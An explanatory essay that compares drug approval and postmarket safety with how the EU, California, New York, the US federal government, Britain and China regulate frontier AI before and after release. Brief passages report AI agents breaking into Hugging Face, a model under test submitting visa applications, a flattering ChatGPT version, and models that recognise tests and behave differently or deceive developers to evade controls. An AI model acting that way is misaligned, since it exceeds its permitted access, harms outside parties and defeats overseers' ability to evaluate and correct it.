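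Safety problems still appear after medicines are approved. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, and katheride reproduces their results in *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent kind) and public safety communications. Over a median follow-up of almost 12 years, 71 of the medicines, or 32%, had at least one such event. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

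Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals, and in most of the other cases doctors could keep using the drug with better information about its dangers, so the figures don't mean that testing before approval failed for a third of medicines. They also leave out the drugs that trials stopped before approval. They show most clearly that even long trials on people miss some risks, which can take years to emerge once patients are using the drug.

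Approval speed seems to matter, but faster approval doesn't always go with more safety problems. Medicines with accelerated approval, which lets promising drugs reach patients on less complete evidence, had later safety events at 2.2 times the rate of other medicines. Those that the FDA approved close to its deadline had 1.9 times the rate. But medicines that it reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others. The easiest cases may have been both quicker to review and safer, so these comparisons can't show what would happen if the FDA reviewed every drug more slowly.

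Newer figures for cancer drugs are higher, but they include ordinary new warnings and precautions, which Downing and colleagues did not count. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of 52 such drugs approved from 2011 to 2020, or 69%, had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. Without the ordinary warnings and precautions, at most 12 drugs, or 23%, would remain. Waiting is also unusually harmful for a patient with an otherwise untreatable cancer, so earlier approval can be the right choice even if it leads to more safety problems being found later.

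The painkiller Vioxx shows the danger of slow correction. Its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attack and stroke, but withdrawal could not undo the deaths and disabilities it had already caused. By then it had been on the market for at least four years "despite murmurings of its side effects", according to *Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes*. Heart attacks are common, so a doctor who saw one patient have one had little reason to blame the drug.

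After Vioxx, Congress strengthened the FDA's monitoring along with its other powers. A 2007 law required the agency to build a national system that uses healthcare data to find the risks of products already on sale, and the FDA launched its Sentinel Initiative the next year. In the decision model's terms, Sentinel is meant to reduce T for harms that trials are too small or too short to find.

Henry and colleagues explain why society doesn't treat every dangerous product like a medicine. Regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX after less than two years of tests, and aircraft makers face a greater threat of liability than drug companies. In the researchers' model, liability becomes less suitable when a good product benefits the public by much more than its maker earns, because the threat of lawsuits may stop the company from developing it. Pandemic vaccines are the clearest case. Each day of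 delay during Covid-19 did so much harm that regulators came under pressure to approve vaccines quickly, and several governments promised to protect manufacturers from lawsuits.

Henry and colleagues contrast two US Supreme Court decisions on medical products. In 2008 the court held that federal approval shielded the maker of a medical device from certain lawsuits, and in 2009 it held that approval of a drug's label did not shield the manufacturer. The second decision fits better with the argument for combining a minimum standard with liability, because a company that can still be sued has a reason to look for dangers the regulator missed.

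### Medical AI that changes after approval

Most medicines stay the same after approval, but a hospital may need to retrain an AI model when its patients or equipment change. If each update needed a full new review, a company might leave a deteriorating model in place because correcting it would cost too much. In the earlier example, ten updates a year at $2.8 million each would cost $28 million.

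US law has a partial solution, called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer of an AI-enabled device describes which changes it intends to make, how it will test them and how they could affect safety. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For instance, a plan for a sepsis model might allow retraining on recent patients, as long as the new version catches at least as many cases as the old one on a fixed set of records.

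This shifts the review from each new version to the procedure for changing versions. It works best when the company can say what will change and measure whether the result is better. A plan to retrain a sepsis model wouldn't cover a decision to let the same software prescribe antibiotics. The approach would be harder to apply to a frontier model, because a training run can produce abilities that its developer didn't predict, and those changes most need a fresh review.

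### Where the comparison with AI fails

A medicine has a stated use, a recommended dose and a defined group of patients, whereas a general-purpose model may have thousands of uses. Traditional tests suit models with a narrow use. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, give the example of an older AI model that could identify lung cancer on a scan but couldn't read a mammogram or summarise a conversation. For general-purpose health AI, they recommend that a product pass thresholds at each phase of development, set according to the risks of the application, and then be monitored to "intercept high-severity failure modes before they potentially escalate into systemic user harm".

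AI systems also change and spread faster than drugs. OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 within about seven months, so a trial as long as a drug's would outlast many versions of the product. A chatbot update can also reach millions of people within days, while a drug reaches patients through individual prescriptions. Pre-release review of AI therefore has to be faster and rely on less evidence, for a product that will expose more people at once.

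Tests of AI systems provide weaker evidence than clinical trials. Unlike a pill, an AI system can recognise a test and behave differently, and after its release people may search for ways to use it to attack others. Even so, the case for holding a system back until it passes its tests is strengthened by the risk to people who never chose to use it, such as those whose data an AI agent steals. Most of a drug's direct risk falls on the patient who takes it, who can discuss the danger with a doctor beforehand.

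For ordinary faults, the comparison with medicines overstates the case for holding a system back. A company can't change a drug that a patient has already taken, but OpenAI replaced the flattering version of ChatGPT for everyone within about five days. By comparison, it typically took 4.2 years just to find a medicine's first safety problem. Correcting an AI system that quickly depends on the company still controlling every copy and on someone noticing the fault.

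## What do laws require before and after release?

Most laws that cover frontier models let the developer decide whether to release them. In the European Union and California, a developer has to assess a model's risks, disclose some of what it finds and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. China requires an official review before a chatbot opens to the public. The US government has no licensing law for AI, yet in June 2026 it forced two of Anthropic's models out of public use and delayed the full launch of one of OpenAI's.

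The table compares the main regimes in December 2026, including two that do not apply yet.

| Regime | Before release | Who can refuse release | Monitoring afterwards | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Conformity assessment, usually by the developer | An outside certifier, for some products | A written plan for tracking performance | 15 days, or 2 to 10 for the worst cases | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
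| EU, models with systemic risk | The developer's own tests and risk assessment | Nobody in advance, but the Commission can demand a withdrawal | Continuing risk assessment | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California | A published safety framework and a report on the model | Nobody | Regular summaries of risks from internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | $1 million per violation |
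| New York (from January 2027) | Similar to California | Nobody | Similar to California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| US federal government | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | Nobody, under the testing order | None | Mandatory, according to the White House | None stated |
| UK | Voluntary tests by AISI | Nobody | No duty specific to frontier models | None specific to frontier models | None |
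| China | Security assessment and filing | The internet regulator | Removing illegal content and correcting the model | No fixed number of days | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |

### Europe's postponed gate

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts most AI products by what people use them for. Its "high-risk" category includes systems for hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight.

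Under Article 43, developers of most stand-alone systems do this assessment themselves. An outside body does it for some biometric systems and for products that already needed outside certification, and it can block their release by refusing a certificate.

Once the system is on sale, Article 72 requires the developer to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life, following a written plan. The plan must be proportionate to the risks, but the Article does not specify how small a fault the developer must be able to detect, or how soon. A plan could satisfy that wording even if it took a year to reveal that a rare failure had become twice as common. Article 73 gives the developer 15 days to report a serious incident to the national authority, 10 days if someone has died and two days if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

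These duties have no track record because the EU has postponed them. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI inside regulated products start in 2028, the later of the two years given in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but they apply only to high-risk systems, so they seem to have no practical effect until the postponed duties start.

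According to the law firm Cobalt, a practical reason for the delay was that the technical standards, the conformity assessment systems and the Commission's guidelines were all unfinished. Developers can hardly pass or fail an assessment before its criteria are settled.

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Grok users were making such images of real people eleven months earlier. The ban applies regardless of how a system performs in testing.

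The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to a timeline from the Luxembourg business group FEDIL. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. Article 55 requires developers of such models to test them, including by red-teaming, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

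The developer can release the model without waiting for a reply from the European Commission. After release, the Commission's AI Office can demand information, evaluate the model itself and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission has been able to fine these developers since 2 August 2026, a general start date that the Omnibus left unchanged, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*.

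A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign it send the AI Office a report on each covered model at about the time of release. They usually have to involve independent evaluators, but they set their own thresholds for acceptable risk. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, which the Act requires "without undue delay": two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as stolen weights, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Meta refused to sign, so it has to find another way to show that it complies.

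### California trusts first and checks later

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for limiting catastrophic risks, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also regularly send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

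*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains the reasoning behind the law. Legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence they lack. It leaves developers to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check the companies' claims. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposed this approach before the law passed.

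So far, SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on checking them. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Carnegie report is more favorable to the law but partly agrees, concluding that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models and must ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents. The report's contributors know the subject well, but not all are disinterested, because some have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the incident reports.

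Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends disclosure by arguing that the field has no agreed standards for dangerous behaviour, so rigid requirements would rest on guesses. This is a fair reason not to write particular tests into a statute, but a weaker reason not to have anyone check whether a developer ran the tests it promised.

In an early dispute under SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework called for. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Because OpenAI had written the rule, the dispute was largely about what the company had meant. Holding developers to their own promises also gives them a reason to make those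 promises vague.

Incident reporting has a similar weakness. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the reporting deadline as 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the statute defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly, to include catastrophic harm, and stolen weights or loss of control that lead to death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so whether it had to be reported would probably have depended on whether their behaviour met the test for deception.

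The public will not see the individual reports, because the law exempts them from California's public records act, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The state can share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other agencies. From January 2027 it must publish anonymised annual summaries.

According to the Carnegie report, New York and Illinois have followed California's approach. New York's RAISE Act shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed that ban. In June 2026 the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft bill in Congress that would temporarily override some of these state laws.

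### Washington's voluntary tests

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a federal testing programme on 2 June 2026. Officials use a classified benchmark to measure how well a model can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners. The programme concerns only cyber capabilities, so it would not test whether a model could help make a biological weapon or whether it misleads its users.

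The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Just Security argues that the president could not have imposed either without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, so it seems to have affected more people than it formally targeted. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch 12 days later.

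Critics with very different politics see this as de facto licensing. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, accepts that the government may have had good reason to act against Mythos, but it objects to the secrecy and wants Congress to require disclosure and judicial review. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same conclusion. In practice, the government had the power to refuse a model, but it did not publicly state what evidence would let one through.

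That statement is still missing. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported on 3 August that the details were final, but officials did not explain which measures they would use or how they would report results. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions*.

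Keeping the test secret is partly defensible, since developers could train a model to do well on a published benchmark, and the tasks might help attackers. But secrecy makes independent checks more important, and there are few. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* points out that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers, assess the models first.

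The government's civilian testing centre is poorly placed to fill the gap. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, but officials there have been reporting informally to a White House office at that office's request, according to PBS NewsHour's *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). If the same office can influence both the tests and the decision to restrict a model, outsiders will find it hard to tell a technical finding from a political one.

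The White House has also started to require incident reports. In October Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported that the White House had responded by requiring companies to disclose and remedy such incidents. The White House called this a national security obligation but did not specify any penalty or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

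### Britain asks, China requires

In Britain, AISI tests frontier models when developers agree to give it access, and it cannot block a release. A company that disliked one set of results could withhold its next model. While companies cooperate, though, voluntary testing can produce better evidence than a legal duty to "evaluate", because none of the Western laws described here specifies a test as demanding as Zero Energy, the simulated network that Astra broke into. British regulators also have some powers over products already in use. Ofcom opened its investigation of X under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue.

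China's rules come closest to a general requirement that chatbots be approved before release. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator. In practice, the company waits for the regulator to accept the filing before launching. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, describes this as a veto over which AI products citizens can use and what those products may output.

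A government can have the power to refuse a release and still rely on a weak test. The technical standard for China's assessment requires people to check at least 1,000 answers, at least 90% of which must be acceptable, so a service could pass with one answer in ten breaking the rules. Even if all 1,000 answers were acceptable, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3%. The standard also focuses on content, such as political subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy, so a model that could break into company networks might pass easily if its answers were acceptable.

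After launch, a Chinese provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. As in Europe, the duty to correct faults is much clearer than any standard for how hard the provider must look for them.

### When the deadline starts

Reporting deadlines have the same gap, because they generally run from the day the developer learns of an incident. OpenAI began to connect its agents with the Hugging Face attack on 20 July 2026. If the incident had qualified, a 72-hour deadline from that date would have expired on 23 July and a 15-day deadline on 4 August. With worse monitoring, OpenAI might have made the connection in September and still reported on time. A shorter deadline speeds up disclosure, but developers won't detect incidents any sooner unless the law also sets a standard for monitoring.

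The laws also differ on whether they cover a model before its release. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research and development before they go on the market. This seems to exclude the unreleased model responsible for most of the attack, but it would not exclude GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. China's measures do not apply to systems that a company does not offer to the public. California's summaries of internal use are therefore unusual because they cover the time when only the developer uses a model, but they contain only the risks that the developer has assessed.

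There is very little evidence yet about enforcement. No fine under SB 53, or under the EU's rules for general-purpose models, seems to have become public. The Commission has been able to fine developers of these models for only four months, and New York's law has not taken effect. A lack of penalties could mean that companies are complying, or that regulators haven't found their violations. California's first annual summary of incidents may help a little, but it won't name companies, so readers can't compare a developer's reports with its public record.
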